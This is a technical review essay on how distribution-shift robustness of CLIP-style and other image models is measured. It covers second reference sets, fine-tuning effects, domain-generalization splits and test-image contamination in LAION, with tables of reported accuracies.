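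The result for optimizers was less conclusive, because most of the runs with one of the team's two optimizers failed to converge and the team had to drop that optimizer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*. They trained models with six optimizers on the same web text and compared the models' losses on 20,480 batches of new text from the same source. Models trained with Adam and Muon, two very different optimizers, differed in loss by nearly the same amount (about 0.07) on every batch. The difference was also nearly constant across batches for the other optimizers and for moderate changes in architecture. It was not constant when models were trained on academic papers or code instead of web text, even with the same optimizer.

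### Which loss is on the horizontal axis

Mayilvahanan and colleagues again use a single reference, plotting loss on FineWeb-Edu on the horizontal axis for all models, including those trained on C4 or The Pile. They call the choice of FineWeb-Edu arbitrary and repeat the main comparisons in an appendix with C4 on the axis. The pretraining data still has by far the largest effect there.

This check shows that different datasets give different curves on either axis. It doesn't show that the same dataset looks best on both, and some of the team's figures suggest that the best dataset depends on the axis. The table below gives the losses of three Mamba models with 421 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. The last column is the average over five tasks.

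| Training data | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on C4 | Loss on The Pile | Average task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.66 | 4.02 | 3.88 |
| C4 | 3.31 | 3.17 | 4.13 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | 3.32 | 3.70 | 2.75 | 4.70 |

The C4 model and the Pile model perform almost equally well on the tasks. With C4 as the reference, the Pile model looks more robust, because it has a lower task loss than a smaller C4-trained model (whose task loss is 4.97) despite a higher C4 loss (3.70 versus 3.25). With The Pile as the reference, the C4 model looks more robust, because it has a lower task loss than a smaller Pile-trained model (whose task loss is 4.93) despite a higher Pile loss (4.13 versus 2.83). These are only a few models, but the same reversal occurs between ImageNet and YFCC models.

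An evaluation like that of Shi and colleagues would predict task loss from the C4 and Pile losses together. Mayilvahanan and colleagues change the reference loss but never combine two. Others have combined many, though for a different purpose. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, predict a model's accuracy on a benchmark as

accuracy = C + A / (1 + exp(k · L + B)),

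where L is a list of losses on more than 200 validation sets, k holds one weight for each, and A, B and C are also fitted. With C = 0 and A = 1, this is the formula for the plane, with losses in place of logit accuracies. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) relates benchmark scores to losses on 9,841 web domains.

Both studies use these relationships to choose training data, and neither judges a model's robustness by its distance from the prediction. A formula with 200 losses would be poorly suited to judging robustness, because it could account for almost any difference between datasets.

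### What a separate line can and can't show

In both fields, models trained on the same data mostly share a line, and models trained on other data often follow a different one. So a different line doesn't prove that a model's developers found a better training method. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu still has a much lower task loss than the other two, and someone who wants a model for those tasks should prefer it. But that advantage comes from the choice of data, and a rival method might do equally well with the same data.

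This rule has exceptions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that some published models were off the curve for their training data, possibly because these models use the same weights for input and output tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that the near-constant difference between models became less regular when they tested on academic papers and code, so the effects of training methods may differ more on unfamiliar text. The curves also describe losses, and a lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. For example, Mamba's loss on one set of science questions followed the curve, although its accuracy never rose above chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing results and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases.

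To credit a method, researchers need to show that it moves models off the line even when they hold the training data fixed. *Nexus* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for a new optimizer, using models with up to 3 billion parameters. The new optimizer reached nearly the same pretraining loss as the standard one it builds on, but its models did better on downstream tasks.

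## SLIP, WiSE-FT and fine-tuned CLIP models

Models trained with SLIP and WiSE-FT, two modifications of CLIP training, keep more of their apparent robustness than ordinary CLIP models when a second reference set is added to the comparison. Their training distributions are also the hardest to specify.

*SLIP* (Mu, Kirillov and colleagues, 2021) combines CLIP with self-supervised learning, which uses images without labels or captions. The training program makes two altered copies of each image, for example by random cropping and color changes, and teaches the network to represent the two copies alike and other images differently. SLIP also trains the network to match images to captions, as CLIP does, and weights the two objectives equally. On YFCC-15M, this raised the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of a mid-sized vision transformer from 37.6% to 42.8%.

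WiSE-FT starts from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on another dataset. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it much more accurate there but often less accurate on shifted images. To avoid this trade-off, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, average the network's weights from before and after fine-tuning:

final weights = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁,

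where θ₀ are the original weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones. With α = 0.5, each counts for half. Averaging two unrelated networks usually gives one that is no better than an untrained network, but here one network is a continuation of the other, and accuracy stays high all the way between them. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same averaging to language models.

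### What a second reference set leaves

Shi and colleagues downloaded the SLIP models that Mu's team trained on YFCC. They also fine-tuned their own YFCC and LAION models on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, and made WiSE-FT versions with α = 0.5. They fitted the baselines without any of these models. Each cell below gives effective robustness first with ImageNet as the only reference, then with both references.

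| Models | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIP, trained on YFCC | +5.25 → −0.12 | +14.47 → +5.75 | +7.71 → +2.11 | +14.79 → +5.02 | +10.56 → +3.19 |
| YFCC, plain fine-tuning | +0.16 → +0.77 | −2.90 → −1.82 | +2.20 → +3.16 | −3.42 → −3.11 | −0.99 → −0.25 |
| YFCC, WiSE-FT | +1.97 → +1.05 | +3.64 → +1.76 | +5.47 → +4.41 | +2.12 → −0.68 | +3.30 → +1.63 |
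| LAION, plain fine-tuning | −0.12 → +0.51 | −4.45 → +2.27 | +3.47 → +7.50 | −4.07 → −2.26 | −1.29 → +2.01 |
| LAION, WiSE-FT | +1.72 → +0.81 | +13.08 → +7.40 | +16.84 → +10.21 | +1.52 → +0.31 | +8.29 → +4.68 |

SLIP loses 70% of its average gain when the second reference is added. A fairer comparison is with the ordinary CLIP models that Mu's team trained on the same images, whose average gain is 5.35 points with one reference and −1.34 with two. SLIP's lead over them is 5.21 points with one reference and still 4.53 with two. The mismatch with ImageNet affects both groups about equally, so it mostly cancels out. Because both groups were trained on the same photographs and captions, this comparison can show the effect of the training method. The lead is uneven, however, at 7.6 points on ImageNet-R and only 0.7 on ImageNet-V2. SLIP models are also more accurate than their CLIP counterparts,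 so part of the lead could come from the plane being slightly wrong at higher accuracies.

With plain fine-tuning from LAION, effective robustness instead rises from −1.29 points to +2.01. Part of this rise comes from the pooled single-reference line, which is well above the ImageNet models, whose average is −5.05. The fine-tuned models' lead over those ImageNet models shrinks from 3.76 points to 2.03.

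On ImageNet-Sketch, however, adding the second reference set makes the prediction worse, and the fine-tuned models are 7.50 points above the plane. Fine-tuning on ImageNet probably lowers a model's accuracy more on the LAION test set than on sketches, so the plane predicts sketch accuracy almost as low as an ordinary ImageNet model's. Shi and colleagues don't report the LAION accuracies that would confirm this. In general, a second reference set lowers a model's effective robustness only if the model does well on that set compared with others of similar ImageNet accuracy.

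WiSE-FT models from LAION keep the largest gain in the study, 10.21 points on ImageNet-Sketch. About a third of their average lead over the ImageNet models remains (4.7 of 13.3 points).

### Which distribution did they train on?

Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about SLIP or WiSE-FT, because their method needs a reference set for each training distribution. SLIP trains on altered versions of YFCC images, which aren't themselves in YFCC, and WiSE-FT produces weights that don't come directly from training on any dataset.

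The worry about SLIP seems the smaller of the two. Its altered images come from the same photographs, and ordinary classifiers also train on cropped and recolored images. Such alterations usually include grayscale conversion, which could make sketches more familiar, but that would hardly explain SLIP's 3.5-point lead over plain CLIP on ObjectNet.

WiSE-FT's averaged model is 10.21 points above the plane on ImageNet-Sketch, and training on both LAION and ImageNet can't fully explain that. The fit already includes 56 models trained on mixtures of the two datasets, and they average only 1.04 points above the plane, with a standard deviation of 2.46. But each of those models was trained on only part of at least one dataset, while the WiSE-FT models could build on a full LAION-15M run followed by training on ImageNet. The WiSE-FT models may therefore be more accurate than any model in the fit,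 and the plane's predictions were already off by 7.49 points on ImageNet-R for the more accurate OpenCLIP models.

### Robustness that fades during fine-tuning

Plain fine-tuning leaves little effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 with either baseline. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022) tracked how it disappears. They took image classifiers trained on large labelled datasets, the largest of which was JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. They fine-tuned these models on ImageNet and measured their accuracy after every epoch (one pass through the training data). They also fine-tuned ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.1. Their baselines were lines fitted to the models that Recht and colleagues had tested.

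In both settings, effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning, peaked and then declined. On ImageNet-V2 it was gone by the end, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any stage. The pattern hardly depended on the learning rate, the loss function or whether training changed the whole network or only its last layer.

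Effective robustness peaked higher for models that had seen more varied data. On CIFAR-10.1, the peak was about a point lower for models trained on a 21,000-class version of ImageNet and then the standard version before CIFAR-10 than for models that went straight from the larger version to CIFAR-10. Andreassen and colleagues also classified ImageNet images with a model trained on JFT but not on ImageNet, matching the two datasets' classes by hand. The model had as much effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 as zero-shot CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. As in the CIFAR-10 comparison, the gain doesn't require captions.

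The decline may occur because the model becomes less robust, as it forgets what it learned from the larger dataset or learns patterns that hold only on ImageNet. Another explanation is that fine-tuning makes ImageNet an in-distribution test set for the model. Its ImageNet accuracy then rises by more than its general ability, so the trend predicts a higher OOD accuracy, and the gain in effective robustness disappears even though the model does no worse on shifted images.

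Andreassen and colleagues tested whether models lose effective robustness during fine-tuning because they forget the first dataset. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained network on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 than without the mixing. Forgetting is therefore not the main cause, at least in that experiment. In their runs on ImageNet, they also trained only the last layer of the pretrained models, so the features learned from JFT did not change.

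### Lost robustness or a matched reference set

Raw OOD accuracy can help distinguish the two explanations. It should fall if the model loses robustness, but hold steady or rise while ImageNet accuracy climbs if only the reference changes.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper in which OpenAI introduced CLIP, reports the effect of fitting a simple classifier to CLIP's features on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy over seven shifted test sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose clearly on ImageNet-V2 and barely changed on two sets of video frames. It fell by 4.7 points on renditions, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A.

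Wortsman and colleagues repeated this experiment with the same CLIP model and also fine-tuned the whole network. The last column in the table below is calculated from their scores and the trend line that Andreassen and colleagues published in 2021. That line has a slope of 0.9225 and an offset of −0.4896 on the logit scale.

| CLIP model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
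|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | +5.8 |
| Last layer trained on ImageNet | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | +0.3 |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | −0.1 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | +1.8 |

Training CLIP's last layer raises its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by 5.3 points but removes nearly all of its effective robustness there, because the trend predicts a rise of 10.8 points. The trained model is still the better classifier for those photographs, and the drop in effective robustness is what one would expect if ImageNet had become a matched reference set.

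CLIP's accuracy does fall on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, by 3 to 5 points in OpenAI's measurements, so some robustness is really lost. If the trend has a slope of 1 on the logit scale and passes through the ResNet-101's scores, the rise in ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% raises the predicted accuracy on these test sets by 13 to 15 points. By this rough calculation, about four-fifths of the drop in effective robustness comes from the higher ImageNet score, and about a fifth from worse performance on the shifted images.

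This split doesn't prove that the higher ImageNet score is all home advantage, because the classifier may also have learned which objects ImageNet's class names refer to, which should help on any test set with those classes. But Mu and colleagues provide separate evidence that the home advantage is large. They trained self-supervised models on either ImageNet or YFCC-15M, then trained only a last layer on ImageNet. The YFCC models were 10.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. When the whole network was fine-tuned, the difference was 0.3 points. Differences in image quality or class balance could account for some of the original gap, but most of it disappears when the whole network can adapt to ImageNet.

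Fine-tuning the whole network does more damage to CLIP. Accuracy on ImageNet-R falls by 9.2 points, and average accuracy on the five shifted sets, including ImageNet-A, falls from 73.4% to 68.6%. The size of this loss depends on the fine-tuning settings. With a smaller CLIP model, Wortsman and colleagues found that learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003 gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracies on shifted images that differed by as much as 8 points. Both models had seen the same data, so a mismatched reference set can't explain that difference. Training only the last layer isn't always safer. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies across six kinds of images and found that OOD robustness was lowest for last-layer training (61%) and highest for full fine-tuning (73%).

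WiSE-FT is the best evidence that a method can help without new data. Its averaged model is more accurate than both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and on every shifted set in the table. (Zero-shot CLIP would score about 2 points higher on ObjectNet with that dataset's own class names.) It beats the fully fine-tuned model by 2.7 points on ImageNet-V2 and 9.6 on ImageNet-R. These raw gains don't depend on any baseline, but how much of them counts as effective robustness depends on the reference sets. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, WiSE-FT's lead in effective robustness over plain fine-tuning of LAION-pretrained models shrinks from 9.58 points to 2.67 when the formula includes LAION accuracy. This is partly because WiSE-FT works by preserving what the model learned from LAION, which the LAION test set measures.

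### When the training data is private

Researchers can't build a matched reference set for models trained on JFT or for OpenAI's own CLIP models, because the training data is private. A test set from a similar collection could serve as a stand-in. For CLIP, it could come from MetaCLIP, which rebuilt CLIP's data by following OpenAI's procedure. But there would be no way to check how closely the stand-in matches, and the home advantage may depend on small details of how the data was selected.

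Instead of looking for a reference set that matches CLIP, researchers can fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet and then use ImageNet as the reference. CLIP's gain on ImageNet-V2 shrinks from 5.8 points to 0.3 when only the last layer changes, so by this test the mismatch explains almost all of the gain. But on the renditions in ImageNet-R, CLIP with a last layer trained on ImageNet still scores 85.3%, whereas the best ImageNet-only model in the 2020 collection of Taori and colleagues scored 57.8%. OpenAI described the average benefit as almost entirely gone after this adaptation, but an average over seven test sets doesn't show how much the results vary between them. The test is imperfect because an adapted CLIP model has still seen far more than ImageNet, so ImageNet matches only the last stage of its training.

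### The image encoders of 2025

Nobody appears to have evaluated any of the leading recent image encoders against several reference sets. Three of the strongest from 2025 are Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's DINOv3 and Perception Encoder.

Their training data would make such an evaluation difficult. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a model trained with captions, self-supervised learning and active data curation. It therefore raises the same problem as SLIP, and active curation adds to it because the choice of examples is part of the training method. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model that learns from images alone. Its developers selected 1.7 billion images from a pool of 17 billion on Instagram and added images that resembled those in existing datasets. They also devoted 10% of training to batches of ImageNet images, so ImageNet is already part of DINOv3's training distribution.

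In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on billions of image-caption pairs. They released the model, code and a video dataset, but did not list the image-caption pairs among the releases. They report "robustness" as a plain average of accuracy on six test sets, including ImageNet itself, with no baseline. In experiments on a fixed set of 2.3 billion pairs, several changes to the training recipe raised this average two or three times as much as they raised ImageNet accuracy. For instance, raising the image resolution at the end of training added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.4 on the average. Holding the data fixed is the right design for attributing gains to a method, but without a trend line these figures don't show effective robustness. The average includes ImageNet-A, where even ordinary ImageNet models gain several points for each point they gain on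 ImageNet.

The DINOv3 paper compares all three encoders, each with a last layer trained on ImageNet. The final column again applies the 2021 trend line, extrapolated because few of the older models came close to these accuracies.

| Encoder | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
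| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 80.2 | +0.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 78.6 | +0.6 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 79.0 | +1.4 |

On ImageNet-V2, SLIP, WiSE-FT and fine-tuned CLIP models are close to a line fitted to models from 2019 and earlier, as is CLIP after its last layer is trained on ImageNet. They score far higher than the older ImageNet models on renditions and sketches, but a single reference set isn't enough to tell how much of this gain comes from better training and how much from drawings among the billions of training images.

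The single-reference measure is also still used in object detection, where a model must locate objects as well as name them. DINOv3's detector scores 65.6 on COCO, a standard set of photographs, and 66.4 on COCO-O, which has the same classes under six kinds of shift. The paper reports an effective robustness of 36.8, which implies that the baseline predicted a COCO-O score of only 29.6. The detector was trained on a second, larger detection dataset before COCO, and its encoder was trained on Instagram images, so COCO matches only a small part of the system's training data.

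## Domain generalization scores split by what pretraining covered

Researchers in domain generalization fine-tune a model on several domains and test it on one they held out. A domain is a kind or source of images, such as cartoons or the pictures from one wildlife camera. The researchers want to know which fine-tuning methods work, but a model can also do well on the held-out domain because of its pretraining, the earlier training on other data. They therefore need to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pretraining.

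Five datasets are standard for domain generalization. PACS has photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes, so a typical experiment trains on the first three styles and tests on sketches. OfficeHome, with 65 classes, and DomainNet, with 345, also vary the style. VLCS combines photographs from four older datasets, and Terra Incognita has animal photographs from cameras in four places.

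These tests assume that the held-out domain is new to the model, but nearly all models now start from pretrained weights, and pretraining may already have covered it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and either fine-tuned the whole network or trained only its last layer. On the photographs in PACS, training only the last layer reached 97.7%, compared with 97.4% for the whole network, so the ImageNet features were already good enough for photographs. On the sketches, training only the last layer reached 45.9%, compared with 77.1% for the whole network.

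Yu and colleagues recommend starting every method from random weights or from self-supervised pretraining, which doesn't use ImageNet's labels. Under their revised protocol, one of ten methods fell from third place to eighth and another rose from seventh to second. But self-supervised pretraining still uses ImageNet's images, and few developers would give up CLIP for a cleaner test. *SHED* (2026), for example, describes a method that starts from CLIP and raises OfficeHome accuracy from 82.4% to 87.7%. These averages don't separate images that CLIP already associated with the right class from the rest.

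### Sorting the test images by alignment

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, keep CLIP as the starting point and sort the test images instead. Before any fine-tuning, they compute an alignment score for each image:

alignment = f(image) · g(text) / (‖f(image)‖ ‖g(text)‖).

Here f and g are CLIP's image and text encoders, and the text is a phrase containing the correct class name, such as "a photo of a dog". The score is the cosine similarity of the two encodings, so it is high if CLIP already associates the image with its class.

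The team dropped images with scores below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and images above 0.40, because they often had the class name written in them. They called the remaining images "in-pretraining" if they scored at least 0.21 and "out-of-pretraining" if they scored less. They fine-tuned an OpenCLIP model with ten methods and two combinations of methods, and tested each on both groups. The table shows average accuracy over the five datasets.

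| Model | All images (%) | In-pretraining (%) | Out-of-pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| MIRO + MPA | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Model that also trained on the held-out domain | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

MIRO keeps the model's internal features close to CLIP's, and MPA averages the weights from many points during fine-tuning. CLIPood, a newer method than either, averages fine-tuned and original weights, much as WiSE-FT does. Every method scored 24 to 29 points lower on the out-of-pretraining images, and CLIPood's small lead over MIRO + MPA disappeared.

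Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretraining rather than learn new features from the training domains. Their results only partly support this, because fine-tuning helps on both in-pretraining and out-of-pretraining images. CLIPood improves on zero-shot CLIP by 5.7 points on in-pretraining images and 9.0 on out-of-pretraining images, though the gains are about equal on the logit scale (0.39 and 0.36). In PACS, it corrected 70 of CLIP's 211 errors on in-pretraining images and 62 of 160 on out-of-pretraining images. Some of the gain on out-of-pretraining images may be a selection effect, because almost any change to the model should help on images that the original model happened to score low.

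The model that also trained on the held-out domain is a better baseline, because its score shows how hard the images are when the domain is familiar. CLIPood scores 6.3 points below it on the in-pretraining images and 18.7 points below it on the other images. Terra Incognita accounts for two-thirds of the larger gap. Without that dataset, the gaps are 0.4 and 7.6 points, so the pattern remains but is much weaker.

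### Alignment and similarity to the pretraining images

To test whether a model does better on images that resemble its pretraining images, Teterwak and colleagues instead split the datasets by each test image's similarity to its closest match in LAION-400M. This produced much smaller differences. Accuracy was 97.2% on the more similar part of PACS and 95.6% on the rest, while on VLCS it was lower on the more similar part (74.8% versus 77.4%). Some test images had exact copies in LAION. The team infers that how well the model learned similar images matters more than whether pretraining included them.

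The inference is plausible, but the comparison favors alignment. Unlike the similarity between two images, the alignment score is computed using the correct answer. Zero-shot CLIP chooses a class by comparing scores that include this one, so the alignment score partly determines whether CLIP gets the image right. The team also chose the threshold of 0.21 because accuracy begins to rise steeply there, so a large gap between the two parts is unsurprising.

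### What a low alignment score can mean

Zero-shot CLIP correctly classifies 81.4% of the "out-of-pretraining" images in PACS and 80.2% in VLCS, although the name suggests that CLIP never learned to recognize them. On DomainNet, it classifies only 26.3% correctly. The number of classes probably explains much of this difference. An image with a low score for its own class is still classified correctly if every other class scores lower, which is more likely with the seven classes in PACS than with the 345 in DomainNet.

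A low score can also come from a wrong label. Teterwak and colleagues sampled images scoring between 0.15 and 0.20, which is most of the out-of-pretraining range, and found that 12% of the labels in OfficeHome and 23% in Terra Incognita were wrong. If the 12% rate holds for all out-of-pretraining images in OfficeHome, and CLIPood never predicts an image's wrong label, its accuracy of 63.9% there corresponds to 72.6% on correctly labeled images. Its gap to the in-pretraining part would shrink from 27 points to about 18, assuming the labels in that part are right. Raising the lower cutoff would remove more of the wrong labels, but also more of the correctly labeled out-of-pretraining images.

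Low scores also have causes that have little to do with pretraining coverage. Scores tend to be lower when the object takes up a small part of the picture. The class "person" dominates the out-of-pretraining parts of PACS and VLCS, perhaps because people rarely caption a picture with such a general word.

Other models show a similar gap between the two parts of the split. After fine-tuning with MIRO + MPA, DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, scored 87.4% on the in-pretraining part of OfficeHome and 58.9% on the other part. OpenCLIP scored 90.7% and 60.0%. Teterwak and colleagues attribute the agreement to similar web data. It could equally mean that the split picks out images that are difficult for any model or mislabeled, in which case the gap would be weaker evidence of what a particular model's pretraining covered.

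### A baseline trained from scratch

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, by Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, compares pretrained models with models trained from scratch on the same task. They fitted an accuracy trend to 78 models trained only on ImageNet, then measured effective robustness as how far 55 pretrained models lay above that trend after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The highest effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was 1.80 points, even though the largest model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-caption pairs. Some of the same models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch.

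All 133 models finished their training on ImageNet, so a mismatched reference set is a poor explanation for the gain on sketches. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike anything in the task's training data, but doesn't correct biases in that data.

They prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier with one weight per input feature. Gradient descent changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs. The trained weights are therefore

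w = w* + P · w₀,

where w* depends only on the training data, w₀ is the starting weights, and P keeps only the part of w₀ at right angles to every training input. Suppose all the training photographs are gray, so a feature that measures color is always zero. Training never changes the weight on that feature. Two models with different starting weights will then agree on every new gray photograph but may disagree on colored ones, so pretraining can help only with the colored ones. The proof assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss, and it doesn't cover deep networks.

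To see whether networks behave similarly, the team altered ImageNet in four ways. Two alterations introduced a bias without adding anything new to the test images:

- Half of the training images had a color tint specific to their class, while the test images had random tints.
- The classes that were rare in training were common in the test set, and vice versa.

The other two made the test images unlike the training images, by tinting only the test images or turning them upside down. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to the biases but a substantial amount to the unfamiliar tints and upside-down images. When 90% of the training images had the class-specific tint, pretraining did help somewhat, perhaps because random tints were so rare in training that they were nearly new to the models.

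They then trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet's images from those of each shifted test set. They counted an image as "out-of-support", meaning unlike the task's training data, if the classifier's output implied that it was less than a fifth as likely to come from ImageNet as from the shifted set. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretrained models' effective robustness was much higher on the out-of-support images than on the rest. This held after they reweighted the images to make both groups equally difficult for the models trained from scratch.

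The in-support parts contained only 162 of the 50,889 sketches and 588 of the 30,000 renditions, so accuracy estimates for them are imprecise. The classifier put four-fifths of ImageNet-V2 in the out-of-support part, although the team says the two parts of that dataset are hard to tell apart by eye. Pretraining helped little on either part, which suggests that an image the classifier labels out-of-support may not show anything new.

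Further experiments tested the claim about bias. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model that learns to recognize blond hair may rely on gender. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole dataset gave little effective robustness, but fine-tuning it on 64 images, all of women, gave a robust and accurate model. Each original image came with an edited copy in which only the hair color differed. The model had evidently learned enough in pretraining to handle men, and the paired images removed the bias.

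The rule has exceptions. Averaging fine-tuned weights with zero-shot ones can reduce the effect of biased task data, because the zero-shot model never learned from that data. Pretraining can also do harm. Models pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 are highly sensitive to tennis balls in an image, whereas models trained only on CIFAR-10 are not.

A model pretrained on two billion web images may do well on sketches because it memorized sketches from its training data, not because it can extrapolate, and comparing it with a baseline trained from scratch can't separate the two. Results on more specialized material suggest that what pretraining covered matters. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), pretrained models did well without task training when only the visual style changed. On first-person kitchen videos,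 the best one reached 39.7%, compared with 59.8% for a model given standard training on the task.

### Making CLIP forget a domain

Retraining CLIP without a given kind of image would show what that kind contributed, but it takes a lot of compute. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead tried to remove knowledge of such images from a trained CLIP model. They trained its image encoder until a classifier could no longer distinguish the encoder's output for DomainNet images from its output for random noise. At the same time, they trained the encoder on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other abilities.

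Average zero-shot accuracy on 33 other datasets fell from 51.1% to 45.5%. Training on the captioned images alone lowered it to 49.7%, so the forgetting caused about four points of the drop. Accuracy fell from 12.1% to 0.3% on DomainNet's quick doodles and from 83.3% to 30.0% on the sketches in PACS.

It is doubtful that the procedure removed knowledge of sketches as such, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that CLIP's skill with sketches depends on having seen similar drawings. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell by only 1.6 to 4.9 points, depending on which of the study's tables one uses. Accuracy on a set of car photographs fell from 52.2% to 30.6%, so the damage wasn't confined to drawings. Fine-tuning the whole altered model on ImageNet, which contains hardly any sketches, raised its accuracy on the PACS sketches to 71.1%, close to the 75.9% that the original CLIP reached after the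 same fine-tuning. The altered model had probably kept much of what it knew about sketches in a form that zero-shot classification couldn't use.

Son and colleagues test their own fine-tuning method, CLIP-DCA, on the altered model. It averages 52.1% on the 33 datasets, compared with 49.0% for ordinary fine-tuning with the same captioned images. But CLIP-DCA also trains on 4,096 generated images in 512 styles, including charcoal sketches and line drawings, so its 79.7% on the PACS sketches doesn't measure performance on an unseen style.

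### Compared with a second reference set

These approaches and the multi-reference evaluation by Shi and colleagues are all meant to discount an advantage that comes from training data, but they control for different things.

| Approach | What it holds fixed | What researchers need | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reference set | Accuracy on a test set from each training source | Test images from every source and about a hundred models | The plane can absorb a real difference in robustness |
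| Split by alignment | The pretrained model and its initial score for each image | The model's weights and correct labels | A low score can reflect a wrong label, a small object or a vague class name |
| Baseline trained from scratch | Accuracy on the task after every model has trained on it | Many models trained only on the task | Remembered images can pass for extrapolation |
| Forgetting | The type of network and most of its pretraining | The model's weights and examples of the domain to remove | Hidden knowledge can return, and unrelated skills can suffer |

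The alignment split, the baseline trained from scratch and the forgetting procedure don't require the pretraining data, so researchers can apply them even to OpenAI's CLIP. Researchers can also use them to answer a different question from the one Shi and colleagues asked. Even if a plane predicts a LAION model's score on sketches, comparing the model with a baseline trained from scratch can show that pretraining on LAION makes it better at sketches than ImageNet training alone does.

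None of them shows whether a model can handle a style that was absent from all its training data, because testing that requires knowing what the data contained. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about models that forecast time series, such as hourly measurements. All its test data was newer than the models, so they couldn't have memorized it, yet the largest advantage appeared in the domain that made up most of one model's pretraining data. The paper recommends holding out whole domains and not just later dates, which is possible only if developers disclose which domains they trained on.

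## CLIP retrained without near-copies of the test images

LAION-400M is public, so researchers can remove chosen images from it, train CLIP again and see how much of its robustness remains. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this to test for sample contamination, where the training data contains copies or near-copies of test images. A model that trained on a test sketch, or a different crop of it, might classify the sketch from memory.

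### Near-copies in both training sets

The team counted a test image as having a near-copy if its CLIP image embedding was within a distance of 0.05 of some training image's embedding. They also checked whether each test image's closest match was in LAION or in ImageNet's training set.

| Test set | Near-copy in ImageNet's training set | Near-copy in LAION-400M | Closest match is in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
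| ImageNet validation | 1,336 (2.67%) | 70 (0.14%) | 16.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10 (0.10%) | 24 (0.24%) | 39.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 18 (0.04%) | 1,553 (3.1%) | 97.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 104 (0.35%) | 297 (0.99%) | 87.9% |
| ObjectNet | 0 | 0 | 63.2% |

Near-copies of test images in the training data could exaggerate CLIP's effective robustness in two ways. Those in LAION may raise CLIP's accuracy on sketches, and those in ImageNet may raise ordinary classifiers' accuracy on the reference set, which lowers the accuracy trend that CLIP is measured against.

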